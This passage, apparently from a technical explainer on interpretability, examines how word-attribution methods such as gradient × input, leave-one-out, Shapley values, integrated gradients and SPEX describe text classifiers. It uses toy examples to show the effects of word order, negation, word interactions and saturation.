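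For sentiment, Pham and colleagues took the word LIME scored highest in each sentence and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the dictionary listed the word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels in the test set. That estimate looks too high, because the dictionary contained only about 57% of the top words and LIME had picked each word based on how strongly it supported the label the model had already given. In a sentence containing both "thrilling" and "dull", for example, the top word would be whichever one matched the model's label.

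The QNLI result is stronger because the researchers switched off parts of the network and measured the effect. A Transformer contains attention heads, which control how much information each word takes from each other word. In RoBERTa, 15 of the 144 heads linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. Switching off these heads cut accuracy on examples the model had classified correctly from 100% to 75.54%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 96.96%.

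This mechanism can survive any shuffle, but it isn't additive. Take an idealised classifier whose logit is the number of words that the question and the passage share, minus a constant:

f = Σₖ qₖpₖ − c

Here qₖ is 1 if word k occurs in the question, pₖ is 1 if it occurs in the passage, and each is 0 otherwise. Shuffling either text leaves f unchanged. But the word "manage" in the question adds 1 if the passage also contains it and 0 if it doesn't, so its contribution isn't a fixed number. Even a survival rate of 100% would therefore not justify reading a heatmap as a list of weights.

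### Shuffling both sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) applied a harsher test to models that label pairs of premise and hypothesis, as in SNLI. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with no word in either sentence keeping its position. For 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a large inference dataset, RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one shuffled version. Its accuracy on the unshuffled examples was 90.6%.

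The 98.7% means very little on its own, because a program that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models were not guessing, since they were usually very confident about the shuffled pairs they labelled correctly. A more informative figure is the share of shuffled versions that a model labelled correctly when it had also labelled the original pair correctly. That share was 70.7% for RoBERTa and 84.2% for InferSent, an older and less accurate network.

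A model that ignored word order entirely would score 100% on this measure. It would also repeat its mistakes on every shuffled version, whereas RoBERTa corrected many of its own. Among the misclassified pairs that RoBERTa labeled correctly after at least one shuffle, it labeled 38.3% of the shuffled versions correctly. Its predictions therefore depend on word order, even though shuffling often doesn't change the label.

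Some labels may survive shuffling because the model partly reconstructs the sentence. The Transformers accepted more of the shuffled versions in which words had neighbours of the same grammatical type as in the training data. The older networks did not show this pattern. Sinha and colleagues speculate that words carry noisy information about their usual neighbours, from which a Transformer can recover some of the original structure. A model that did this would be using its knowledge of word order, but its unchanged labels would suggest that it had none.

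Two experts did worse than RoBERTa on the shuffled pairs, labelling 200 of them with accuracies of 58.1% and 37.8%. But the researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so comparing these figures directly with its 100% is unfair to the experts.

### Training against shuffled inputs

A model that can use word order but usually doesn't might use it more after extra training. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the usual task. They measured the effect with a sensitivity score, s = (100 − p)/50, where p is the percentage of correct answers that stay correct after shuffling. A score of 0 means every answer stayed correct, and 1 means accuracy fell to chance.

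| Task | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | +1.01 |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

Sensitivity rose by half or more on most tasks and nearly doubled on three. Average accuracy over five training runs also improved on most tasks, as Pham and colleagues report, but the gains were tiny except on RTE.

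Sinha and colleagues rewarded RoBERTa for being uncertain about shuffled pairs, as Feng and colleagues had done with reduced questions. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%, and the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. The researchers note that this is well above zero, but a model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about a third, so there may be little room for improvement. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) adds an explicit "invalid input" class instead. Models trained this way on MNLI also flagged shuffled examples from ANLI, a harder inference dataset they had not trained on.

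All three remedies show that the networks had access to word order and that ordinary training did little to reward using it. The remedies changed accuracy only slightly, and if a model becomes much more sensitive to order while its test score stays about the same, few of the test examples can depend on order. In a film review, for example, the word "thrilling" is informative even to a model that uses word order.

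Some labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers had to identify which language model had written a text. With the words shuffled, their accuracy was still 88.9%, 88.9% and 68.3% in three comparisons, partly because models use common words like "the" and "and" at different rates. A high score on shuffled text here is not evidence that the classifier would ignore word order in a task that required it. On ANLI, a dataset designed to be difficult for existing models, Pham and colleagues measured a word-order sensitivity of 0.63, higher than on any of their main tasks except CoLA.

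### How a recurrent classifier adds up words

Shuffling treats the classifier as a closed box. For recurrent networks, researchers have also worked out how the sum over words comes about inside. A recurrent network updates an internal state h, a list of a few hundred numbers, with every word it reads. After the last word, T, it computes the logit from the state:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  f = w · h_T + b

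*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) introduced the method for sentiment classifiers. The analysis starts by searching for fixed points, states h* that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives an empty input. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the update:

hₜ − h* ≈ J_rec (hₜ₋₁ − h*) + J_in xₜ

J_rec and J_in are matrices of derivatives that describe how the updated state depends on the previous state and on the new word, respectively. Applying the update repeatedly shows that the word at position t contributes (J_rec)^(T−t) J_in xₜ to the final state.

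How long that contribution lasts depends on the eigenvalues of J_rec. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to one direction in the state space, and at every step the network multiplies the part of the contribution in that direction by λ. That part fades over roughly 1/|ln|λ|| words, which is about 1.4 words for λ = 0.5 and about 100 for λ = 0.99.

In trained sentiment networks, changes to the state fade within a few words along almost every direction, but barely fade along one. The fixed points lie along a line in that direction. "Awesome" moves the state towards the positive end of the line, "awful" moves it towards the negative end, and the state stays where it is until the next informative word. If each word has the same effect on the state everywhere on the line, the final logit is a constant plus one number per word, so the network is additive and ignores word order.

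*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended this to more classes. With three news topics, the fixed points fill a triangle because the network needs only the relative evidence for each class, which two numbers can record. "Football" moves the state towards the sports corner by about the same amount from anywhere in the triangle. Star ratings also need two numbers, roughly the direction and the strength of the sentiment, so several uses of "poor" don't add up to one "horrible". *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to classifiers of users' requests.

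Whether a network ignores word order depends partly on how it was trained, so two networks with the same design and data can differ. Aitken and colleagues varied a penalty on large weights, a common safeguard against overfitting. For star ratings, the networks with the lightest penalties were the most accurate, and they lost accuracy when the researchers shuffled the test reviews. As the penalty grew, this sensitivity to order disappeared first, and accuracy became the same on shuffled and ordered text.

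### Words that change the effect of later words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied the effects of context that a sum of individual word scores leaves out. Their best network, a GRU (a common recurrent design), classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95.84% accuracy. Shuffling the words in each review lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

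They began with an invented language, in which they could set the correct answers. "Good" counted as +1 and "bad" as −1, a word like "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" reversed the sign of the next four. In the trained network, "good" moved the state along the line, as expected. "Extremely" moved it off the line, into a region where J_in is different, so the next word had a larger effect. The state returned to the line one word after "extremely" and four words after "not".

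To find such modifiers in real reviews, the researchers took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed J_in:

ΔJ_in = J_in(state after the word) − J_in(state on the line)

Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and also less obvious words such as "zero" and "two", probably because of phrases like "zero stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where modifiers push the state. The effect of these pushes faded over an average of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

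The researchers then removed this part of the state after every word. The network could still add up sentiment but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell by about as much as it had when the words were shuffled. This is good evidence that most of the accuracy the network gains from word order comes from the modifier mechanism.

### How far an augmented bag of words gets

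Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a simple model. A plain bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed weight β. Their augmented model adds a second weight β′, which counts only near a modifier:

f = b + Σₜ [β(t) + m(t) β′(t)]

Here β(t) and β′(t) are the weights of the word at position t. The factor m(t) is the sum of α·e^(−s/τ) over the preceding modifiers, where s is the distance in words from the modifier to position t, and each modifier has its own strength α and duration τ. The researchers used 400 modifiers and three sets of extra weights. Some versions also gave extra weight to words near the start and end of a review, because the GRU did so.

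| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Share of the gap to the GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
| Extra weights near the start and end | 94.37% | 35% |
| Modifiers rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76% | 52% |
| Modifiers with extra weights | 95.40% | 81% |
| Modifiers and start/end, with extra weights | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

The start-and-end model recovers about a third of the gap without any interaction between words. Like other models with position weights, it is additive for reviews of a given length, but word order still affects its output. Modifiers add interactions, because the contribution of "awesome" then depends on whether "not" precedes it. Shuffling disrupts both position effects and interactions, so the drop in accuracy can't show how much comes from interactions.

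The results on IMDB film reviews are less clear-cut. The GRU was barely better than the plain bag of words (89.63% against 89.47%), and the full augmented model beat both with 90.75%. The best recurrent network, an LSTM, reached 91.59%, so the augmented model closed about 60% of the gap between the plain bag of words and the LSTM. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two models make the same predictions or make them in the same way. For the Yelp GRU, the experiment that removed the modifier directions makes the case much stronger.

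### Linearising around states and around one input

This analysis uses first derivatives, as gradient × input does, but evaluates them at different points. For one review, the gradient with respect to a word is a product of J_in at that word and J_rec at every later word, all evaluated at the states that review produces. Gradient × input gives one set of scores for each review.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo instead compared derivatives at several states. In the invented language, "good" adds 1 to the logit from a state on the line and 2 from the state after "extremely". The difference between the two is the interaction. A gradient computed only on "extremely good" reflects the doubled effect of "good" but doesn't separate the word's usual weight from what "extremely" added, so a model in which "good" always added 2 could give the word the same score.

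The state-based method also relies on a linear approximation, from an empty input to a whole word, which could also fail. The researchers checked it against the full network in the invented language, where the linear estimate was about 92% of the true change in output. They also had to confirm that the network's states stay near the fixed points. Users of gradient heatmaps seldom run comparable checks on each text.

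### Large language models as classifiers

The results of recent studies of large language models depend on what is reordered. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) has language models judge whether film reviews are positive after the words in each review are shuffled. It treats the shuffled reviews as far outside the models' normal input, so declining to classify them is an acceptable response.

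*Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports a loss of only 0.6% in accuracy when 5% of the words moved by up to five tokens. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested much heavier shuffling, but on extracting answers rather than classifying texts. Models received written reasoning for competition mathematics problems and had to give the final answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced them. The reasoning probably often contains the answer, so a model could find it without following the argument.

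Moving whole sentences or sections can lower accuracy more. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always made language models less accurate. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reordered the sentences in clinical descriptions of children with suspected appendicitis without changing the facts. GPT-5.5 then classified 62.4% of one hospital group correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B classified 47.5% correctly. Several language models lost more accuracy than a hybrid system that leaves the diagnosis to a conventional machine-learning model. Sentence order carries no medical information in this task, so a classifier that ignored it would be better.

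Large language models might cope with shuffled words by restoring the original order internally, as Sinha and colleagues suspected of smaller Transformers. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) casts some doubt on this by testing whether models can restore scrambled fixed expressions. Even for expressions they could explain well in normal form, models recovered only 18.4% of the versions in which no neighbouring parts had stayed together, and 40.2% of those with two neighbouring pairs intact. Writing out the correct order may be harder than using it internally, so the experiment doesn't rule the explanation out.

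## Negation and other words that change each other's effect

In the Yelp network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied, most of the accuracy gained from word order came from modifiers such as "not", which change how strongly the words after them affect the prediction. A list with one score per word cannot represent this effect.

### "Not good" in numbers

Let n be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and define g in the same way for "good". A toy sentiment classifier computes the logit

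f = g − 2ng

Suppose a classifier scores a text as g − 2ng, where g is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and n is defined the same way for "not". It gives 1 to "good", −1 to "not good", and 0 to both "not" alone and an empty text. The classifier ignores word order, so "good not" also gets −1. But it isn't additive, because the term −2ng makes each word's effect depend on whether the other is present.

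At "not good", the derivatives are ∂f/∂n = −2g = −2 and ∂f/∂g = 1 − 2n = −1. Both inputs equal 1, so gradient × input gives −2 for "not" and −1 for "good". Leave-one-out gives the same scores, since deleting "not" raises the output from −1 to 1 and deleting "good" raises it from −1 to 0. The linear approximation is exact for each deletion because f is linear in each input when the other is fixed.

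But the two scores sum to −3, while the output is −1. As with the study-room recogniser, the sum includes the interaction once for each word involved.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoid the double counting. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output when that word is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words could be added. If "not" is added first, it changes the output by 0, and "good" then changes it by −1. If "good" is added first, it changes the output by 1, and "not" then changes it by −2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because ∂f/∂n averages −1 and ∂f/∂g averages 0 as both inputs increase together from 0 to 1.

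| Score at "not good" | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A word's Shapley value is its individual effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, a rule that *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses to relate different kinds of score. "Good" has an effect of 1 by itself and receives half of a two-word interaction of −2, so its Shapley value is 0.

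Each score is correct by its own definition, but each can mislead. A reader who sees −1 for "good" may conclude that the classifier treats it as a negative word, and one who sees 0 may conclude that the classifier ignores it. "Good" is positive alone and negative after "not", and no single number can represent both effects. An additive model a + bn + cg, where n and g are 1 if "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise, cannot match the classifier. Matching its scores for the empty text, "not" alone and "good" alone requires a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The model then gives "not good" a score of 1, while the classifier gives it −1. A full description needs a third number for the pair: 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −2 for their interaction.

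### The second-order term

The missing number appears in the next term of the Taylor expansion:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · ∇f(x) + ½ hᵀHh

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry for two inputs is the rate at which the gradient for one changes with the other. Here ∂²f/∂n∂g = −2, and the other second derivatives are zero.

Deleting both words from "not good" means h = (−1, −1). The gradient alone predicts an output of −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 for the empty text. The second-order term adds −2, which gives the correct answer, 0. The result is exact because f contains no product of more than two inputs. The study-room recogniser, which has a term for "desk", "lamp" and "book" together, would also need a third-order term.

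A real network represents each word i as a vector xᵢ, so the Hessian has a block of numbers Hᵢⱼ for every pair of words. The product xᵢᵀHᵢⱼxⱼ estimates the interaction between words i and j. A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs. The Hessian also has a block Hᵢᵢ for each single word, which describes how the output curves as that word's embedding changes. This curvature makes the linear approximation less accurate, but it isn't an interaction between words.

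### The shifting heatmap

Feng and colleagues give an example in which deleting one word changes another word's score. The question-answering network DrQA reads a paragraph about a QuickBooks contest in which Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial, and is asked "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The researchers recalculated the heatmap at each step of input reduction. "Advertisement" was the most important word in the question at the second step, but the least important after one more deletion.

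A model has first-order sensitivity to a word if removing the word changes the output, and second-order sensitivity if removing it changes the other words' scores. The heatmap shifts when the model has little first-order sensitivity to the removed word but a lot of second-order sensitivity. Earlier work on image classifiers produced similar shifts by searching for alterations that would disrupt the heatmap, but here, deleting the least important word was enough.

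The heatmap used leave-one-out, so the linear approximation can't be to blame. Leave-one-out also gives an exact expression for the shift. Write x₋ᵢ for the text without word i. When word j disappears, the score of word i loses

[f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)] − [f(x₋ⱼ) − f(x₋ᵢ₋ⱼ)]

The interaction between two words, measured by deletion, is one word's score with the other present minus its score with the other deleted. It is zero for every pair in an additive model. In "not good" it is −2, because the score of "good" is −1 with "not" present and 1 with "not" deleted.

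"Not" has a large score of its own, however, and the puzzling part of the QuickBooks example is that the deleted word had the lowest score. Another toy model can reproduce this:

f = 1 − u + uv

Let v stand for "advertisement" and u for the deleted word. With both present, the output is 1. Deleting only u leaves the output at 1, so u scores 0. Deleting only v lowers it to 0, so v scores 1. Once u is deleted, deleting v no longer changes the output, so v's score falls to 0. The word u lowers the output by 1 unless v is present to cancel the effect. Its score of 0 is therefore the sum of two opposite effects, but a heatmap would show u as having no effect.

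DrQA's logits don't necessarily contain an interaction of this kind. Feng and colleagues measured changes in probability, and DrQA chooses among many possible answers. Suppose one word raises the logit of a rival answer and "advertisement" lowers it. Once the first word is deleted, the rival is improbable with or without "advertisement", so "advertisement" has almost no effect on the probability, even if every logit is additive. With only two classes this can't happen, because the sigmoid preserves the ranking of the words. A single example can't show whether the change comes from an interaction in the logits or from their conversion to probabilities. In either case, the heatmap describes the current text correctly but would mislead a reader who treated its scores as fixed weights.

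### Contextual decomposition and Integrated Hessians

By 2018, researchers had begun to score combinations of words. That year, Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition for LSTM networks. At every step, the method splits the network's internal state into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a remainder. It can therefore score "not good" as a phrase, and a reader can compare that score with the scores of the two words.

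Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of inputs, without tying the method to one kind of network. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each word a score, and the second explains that score in terms of all the words. For "not good", the first pass gives the formulas −ng for "not" and g − ng for "good". The second pass then splits them as follows:

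| | Due to "not" | Due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score of "good" | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The four numbers sum to the output, −1, and "good" now has a positive effect of its own and a negative interaction with "not". But the interaction totals −1 instead of −2, because the method assigns the other half to the words' own effects. As a result, "good" gets a score of 0.5 for its own effect, when its true effect alone is 1. Even a table of pair scores therefore depends on a convention for dividing interactions.

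### Second derivatives in language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to explain which earlier tokens led a language model to its next one. Their score for token i is

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much the token can influence the prediction through the attention layers. Sᵢ is the size of the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability. Iᵢ measures how much the model's predicted distribution changes when the researchers mask the token. They set both weights, β and γ, to 0.5.

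HETA still gives one score per token, and the score is never negative, so it can't show that "not" reverses "good". It's also unclear whether Sᵢ includes interactions. The theoretical appendix defines Sᵢ as the sum of the absolute values of all second derivatives involving the token, including those shared with other tokens, but the formula for estimating it keeps only the block Hᵢᵢ, the token's own curvature. For f = g − 2ng, Sᵢ is 2 for both words under the definition and 0 for both under the estimate.

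Soft-NC tests how the output shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their attribution scores. On a test of long-range dependencies with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA's reported Soft-NC score was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the best competing method. The second derivatives can't account for most of HETA's performance, because they scored 2.89 on their own, averaged over several datasets, compared with 9.78 for the full method.

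A better test of the Hessian terms' value is to replace them with squared gradients and leave the rest of HETA unchanged. This lowered a deletion-based measure of faithfulness from 0.61 to 0.52, so curvature seems to add something. It also cut the running time from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. An approximation of the Hessian took 330 seconds and scored 0.59. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. HETA also agreed best with labels marking the relevant words, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced those labels, so that result isn't evidence of agreement with people.

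### Finding interactions by masking

Kang and colleagues introduce SPEX, a method that needs no derivatives, with the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither is a positive word. SPEX instead assigns a positive effect to the pair.

The method hides many different sets of words behind a placeholder token, runs the model on each masked text and fits a surrogate model to the outputs. The surrogate is a Fourier expansion, which has one coefficient F(k) for every set of words k:

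f̂(m) = Σₖ F(k) · (−1)^(number of words of k that are kept in m)

For the toy classifier, two terms are enough:

f = ½(−1)ⁿ − ½(−1)ⁿ⁺ᵍ

The coefficients are ½ for "not", 0 for "good" and −½ for the pair. They differ from the effects, which are 0, 1 and −2 in the same order, but a fixed formula converts one set of numbers into the other.

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of words, far too many to test. SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets have large coefficients. To find them, it chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, and then decodes the model's outputs. The method can fail if many interactions matter at once.

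Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured R², the share of the variation in the logit that a surrogate predicts across randomly masked copies of a text. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. The best additive surrogate for the toy classifier, ½ − n, has an R² of 0.5.

| Words in the review | One number per word | Words and pairs | SPEX |
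|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | too slow to run | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too slow to run | 0.71 |

The additive figures come from regressions fitted to this kind of masked text, so they are close to the best that any list of word scores could achieve on this test. Adding pairs of words accounts for most of what the single-word scores miss in short reviews, which suggests that larger groups matter much less there. Shapley values used as weights did far worse, with an R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and below zero on reviews of 32 words or more. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values must sum to the output for the full text but need not predict the outputs for masked texts.

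These figures come from reviews with about half their words randomly masked. DistilBERT may be more additive close to the original text, where users compute gradients.

SPEX also requires many model runs. In these experiments it used between 16,128 and 43,008 masked samples per review. (An 11-word review has only 2,048 possible maskings, which makes the perfect score in the first row less impressive.) *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten with the same R². When a large set of words has a large coefficient, the sets with one word fewer usually do too, and ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which learn such nested patterns well. Some of this nesting comes from the Fourier form itself, because a pure three-word product such as desk·lamp·book has equally large coefficients for all its subsets. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs wherever the nesting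 comes from, but reviews of 256 to 512 words still took thousands. With fewer samples than it needs, SPEX often did no better than an additive surrogate.

Interactions between words can suggest explanations that scores for individual words don't. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was repeating the answer to the familiar puzzle. The researchers didn't test that explanation separately, so the example doesn't prove it.

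*SPEX* also reports that its interactions match the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering questions in HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the human annotations list the sentences without showing how their facts combine. Matching the annotations shows that SPEX found the right facts, but not that it correctly described how they combine.

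### The case for first-order scores

Gradient × input is fast, and its output is easy to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 Fourier coefficients to describe a prediction well, and concede that interactions are harder to read than separate word scores.

First-order scores are accurate where second derivatives are small. Pramanik and colleagues give the exact error of a gradient estimate as ½|hᵀHh|, where h is the difference between the two inputs and H is the Hessian at some point between them. They also claim that the error must be large whenever all the Hessian's eigenvalues are far from zero, but "not good" is a counterexample. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, yet the gradient exactly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone and is wrong only when both are deleted. The scores of −2 and −1 are therefore correct for someone who wants to know what deleting one word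 would do, despite the interaction.

The small gap on Yelp between the plain bag of words and the GRU suggests that many predictions also depend little on interactions between words. Such averages are less reassuring for a user who wants to explain one review, because it may be among the few in which a "not" decides the label.

Gradient × input scores can help identify texts in which words change each other's effect. In an additive model, the scores sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output with every embedding set to zero. For "not good" the sum is −3 and the difference is −1, so the scores can't be the weights of an additive model. The check requires one extra run of the classifier. It doesn't show which words interact, and a mismatch may come from curvature within a single embedding. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, so a match doesn't prove that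 the classifier is additive.

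## Confident predictions with gradients near zero

When the word scores for a text don't add up to the change in output, interactions between words are one possible cause. But the sum can be far off even for a classifier that has no interactions and ignores word order. Take one that counts the positive words in a text and multiplies the count k by 3:

f = 3k,  p = σ(3k)

Each positive word is an input that equals 1 if present and 0 if absent, so gradient × input equals the gradient for each word present. With three positive words, the logit is 9 and the probability is 0.99988. The gradient of the probability for each word is 3p(1 − p), or about 0.00037. Deleting all three words lowers the probability by about 0.5, to 0.5, but their scores sum to only 0.0011.

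The cause is saturation. The sigmoid is almost flat at high logits, and the gradient describes only that flat stretch.

| Positive words | Probability | Gradient × input, per word | Leave-one-out, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95257 | 0.1355 | 0.4526 |
| 2 | 0.99753 | 0.0074 | 0.0450 |
| 3 | 0.99988 | 0.00037 | 0.0023 |

Leave-one-out scores shrink too, because two positive words are enough for a probability of 0.9975. The scores still rank the words within one text, but they can't be compared between texts. The gradient score for "superb" is about 366 times as large in a review with one positive word as in a review with three, although the classifier gives the word the same weight in both. With six positive words, standard single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, and software that computes p(1 − p) from it returns a gradient of exactly 0.

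When scores are computed on the logit, each word gets exactly 3 in every text, and the scores sum to the logit. The classifier is a perfect bag of words, so the tiny scores come entirely from converting logits to probabilities and aren't evidence about how the classifier combines words.

Saturation can also happen inside a network, for instance in its attention layers, and then switching to the logit doesn't help. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A similar text classifier would have the logit min(k, 1), where k is the number of positive words in the text. With two positive words, gradient × input and leave-one-out both give each word 0, yet deleting both words lowers the logit by 1. Here the zeros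 do reflect how the model combines words, because each word makes the other redundant, which is an interaction of −1.

### Which output to differentiate

These examples favour the logit over the probability, but logits have a problem of their own when the classifier has one per class and a softmax converts them to probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

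e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels, but it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g. Since g can be any function, two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every text and completely different logit heatmaps. The training loss is the same for every g because it depends only on the probabilities.

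Suppose the counting classifier has a positive logit of 3k and a negative logit of 0. Now add 5t to both, where t is the number of times "the" occurs. For a text with three positive words and one "the", the scores after this change are:

| Output differentiated | Each positive word | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.00037 | 0 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0.00037 | 0 |
| Positive logit | 3 | 5 |
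| Positive logit minus negative logit | 3 | 0 |

The heatmap for the positive logit gives its highest score to "the", which has no effect on any prediction. Leave-one-out on that logit has the same error. The shift g does not affect the probability or its logarithm (the training loss with its sign reversed), but both saturate. The difference between two logits is also unaffected, because g cancels in the subtraction, and it does not saturate at the softmax. A classifier with one logit and a sigmoid needs no correction, since its logit equals log(p/(1 − p)), which depends only on the probability p.

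With three or more classes, the user has to choose which rival class's logit to subtract. An alternative is log(p/(1 − p)) for the predicted class, which compares it with all the others together. Its gradient is the predicted class's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients, and it also doesn't approach zero merely because the prediction is confident.

The argument shows only that logit gradients could be meaningless. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers look sensible. They suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what inputs in its class look like, so its gradient reflects what is typical of the class. When they trained an image classifier to make this implicit model more accurate, its gradient maps improved, but its classification accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Making the implicit model less accurate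 made the maps worse. If text classifiers behave similarly, a logit heatmap might highlight words that are common in positive reviews but don't distinguish them from negative ones. Their experiments used only images, but taking the difference between logits takes almost no extra computation.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients over a path that includes the steep part of the curve. The path starts at a reference input x′, which stands for a text without the relevant information, and runs in a straight line to the actual text x:

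IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the chosen output, ∇ᵢ is the gradient for word i, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the text. Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

In the counting example, let the reference be a text with no positive words. At point α the logit is 9α, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99988 along the path, and each of the three words gets

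3 · ∫₀¹ σ′(9α) dα = (σ(9) − σ(0))/3 ≈ 0.167

The scores sum to 0.49988, the full difference in probability between the text and the reference. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model. But about 98% of each score comes from the first half of the path, where the input is closer to the reference than to the text. The method avoids the flat region by relying on the model's behavior far from the text it explains.

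Other paths also satisfy completeness and can give different scores. Adding the three words one at a time gives the first word 0.4526, the second 0.0450 and the third 0.0023, although the classifier treats them identically. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over all orders of adding the words, as Shapley values do, also gives each word 0.167 here. But the two methods disagree on the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The paper calls the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

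A score of 0.167 is a much better description than 0.00037, but it depends on how many positive words the text contains. The same word scores 0.45 in a text with one positive word and 0.25 in a text with two. For this classifier, using the logit is simpler and more accurate. Integrated gradients is more useful when the saturation is inside the network. For f = min(k, 1) with two positive words, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each word scores 0.5 instead of 0.

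### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but near the actual input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the input N times and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₛ ∇f(x + εₛ)

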